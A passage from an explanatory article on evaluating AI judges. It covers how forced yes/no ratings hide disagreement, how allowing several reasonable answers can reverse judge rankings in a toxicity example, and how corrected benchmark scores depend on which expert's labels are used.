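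Suppose raters must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a reply oversteps into diagnosis. For one reply, 30% think only "yes" is right, 40% think only "no" is right, and 30% would accept either. If the last group splits evenly, 45% of raters answer "yes". Another reply might also get 45% from raters who each accept only one answer. The recorded rates are the same, but 60% of raters would accept "yes" for the first reply and 45% for the second. Collecting more yes-or-no answers won't reveal this difference.

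Requiring a single answer for ambiguous replies can make a good judge look bad. Suppose people and a judge both consider the same 30% of replies open to either answer. If people always choose "no" for those replies and the judge always chooses "yes", they disagree on 30% of replies even though they assess every reply the same way. A judge that misreads 15% of replies but settles unclear cases as people do would appear more accurate.

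Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for when to use it. In their simulations, one rating per item with a "maybe" option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without one. Across 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs, judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse, by the researchers' measure, than those selected with sets of reasonable answers.

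Their most striking example concerns toxic online comments. By the usual method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge and Mistral Small the second worst, but Mistral came first when the researchers allowed for several reasonable answers. The original raters had given only one answer each, so the researchers had to assume which others they would have accepted. In one analysis, the researchers varied the share of people who would also have accepted "toxic" after choosing "not toxic" or "hard to say". Sonnet agreed best with people's decisions when this share was 20% or less, and Mistral did at 30% or more. Mistral's agreement rose from 6% to 100% as the share went from 0 to 40%. Mistral had probably flagged almost every comment, so its agreement was high once the assumption made almost every comment count as toxic. This shows that the choice of method can reverse a ranking, but it is weak evidence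 that Mistral was the better judge.

### Which expert should the correction match?

Even with perfect calibration, the corrected score depends on whose labels the researchers use. Experts often disagree about what should pass, so consider a strict and a lenient one who differ only on a disputed group of replies:

| Type of reply | Share of chatbot A's replies | Share of chatbot B's replies | Strict expert | Lenient expert | Judge passes |
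| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly good | 50% | 55% | Pass | Pass | 90% |
| Disputed | 20% | 5% | Fail | Pass | 60% |
| Clearly bad | 30% | 40% | Fail | Fail | 30% |

The judge's raw score is 0.66 for A and 0.645 for B. Its sensitivity on A is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.58 when measured against the strict expert, so A's corrected score is (0.66 + 0.58 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.58 − 1) = 0.50. When measured against the lenient expert, its sensitivity is 0.814 and its specificity is 0.70, so A's corrected score is 0.36/0.514 = 0.70. Each corrected score is right for its expert, and both are calculated from the same judge verdicts.

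The experts also rank the chatbots differently. With separate error rates for each chatbot, the strict expert's labels give A 0.50 and B 0.55, while the lenient expert's labels give A 0.70 and B 0.60.

This judge treats each type of reply the same way whichever chatbot wrote it, but its error rates still differ between chatbots. Measured against the strict expert's labels, its specificity is 0.58 on A and 0.67 on B, because a larger share of A's failures are disputed replies, which the judge tends to pass. Correcting B's score with A's error rates therefore gives 0.47 and wrongly ranks B below A.

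Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, and they leave the choice of rule to the user. Averaging the two experts would give A 0.60 and B 0.575, but that is just another possible target. The benchmark's designers have to decide whether disputed replies pass, fail or count for half, and they should do so before they see which chatbot the choice helps.
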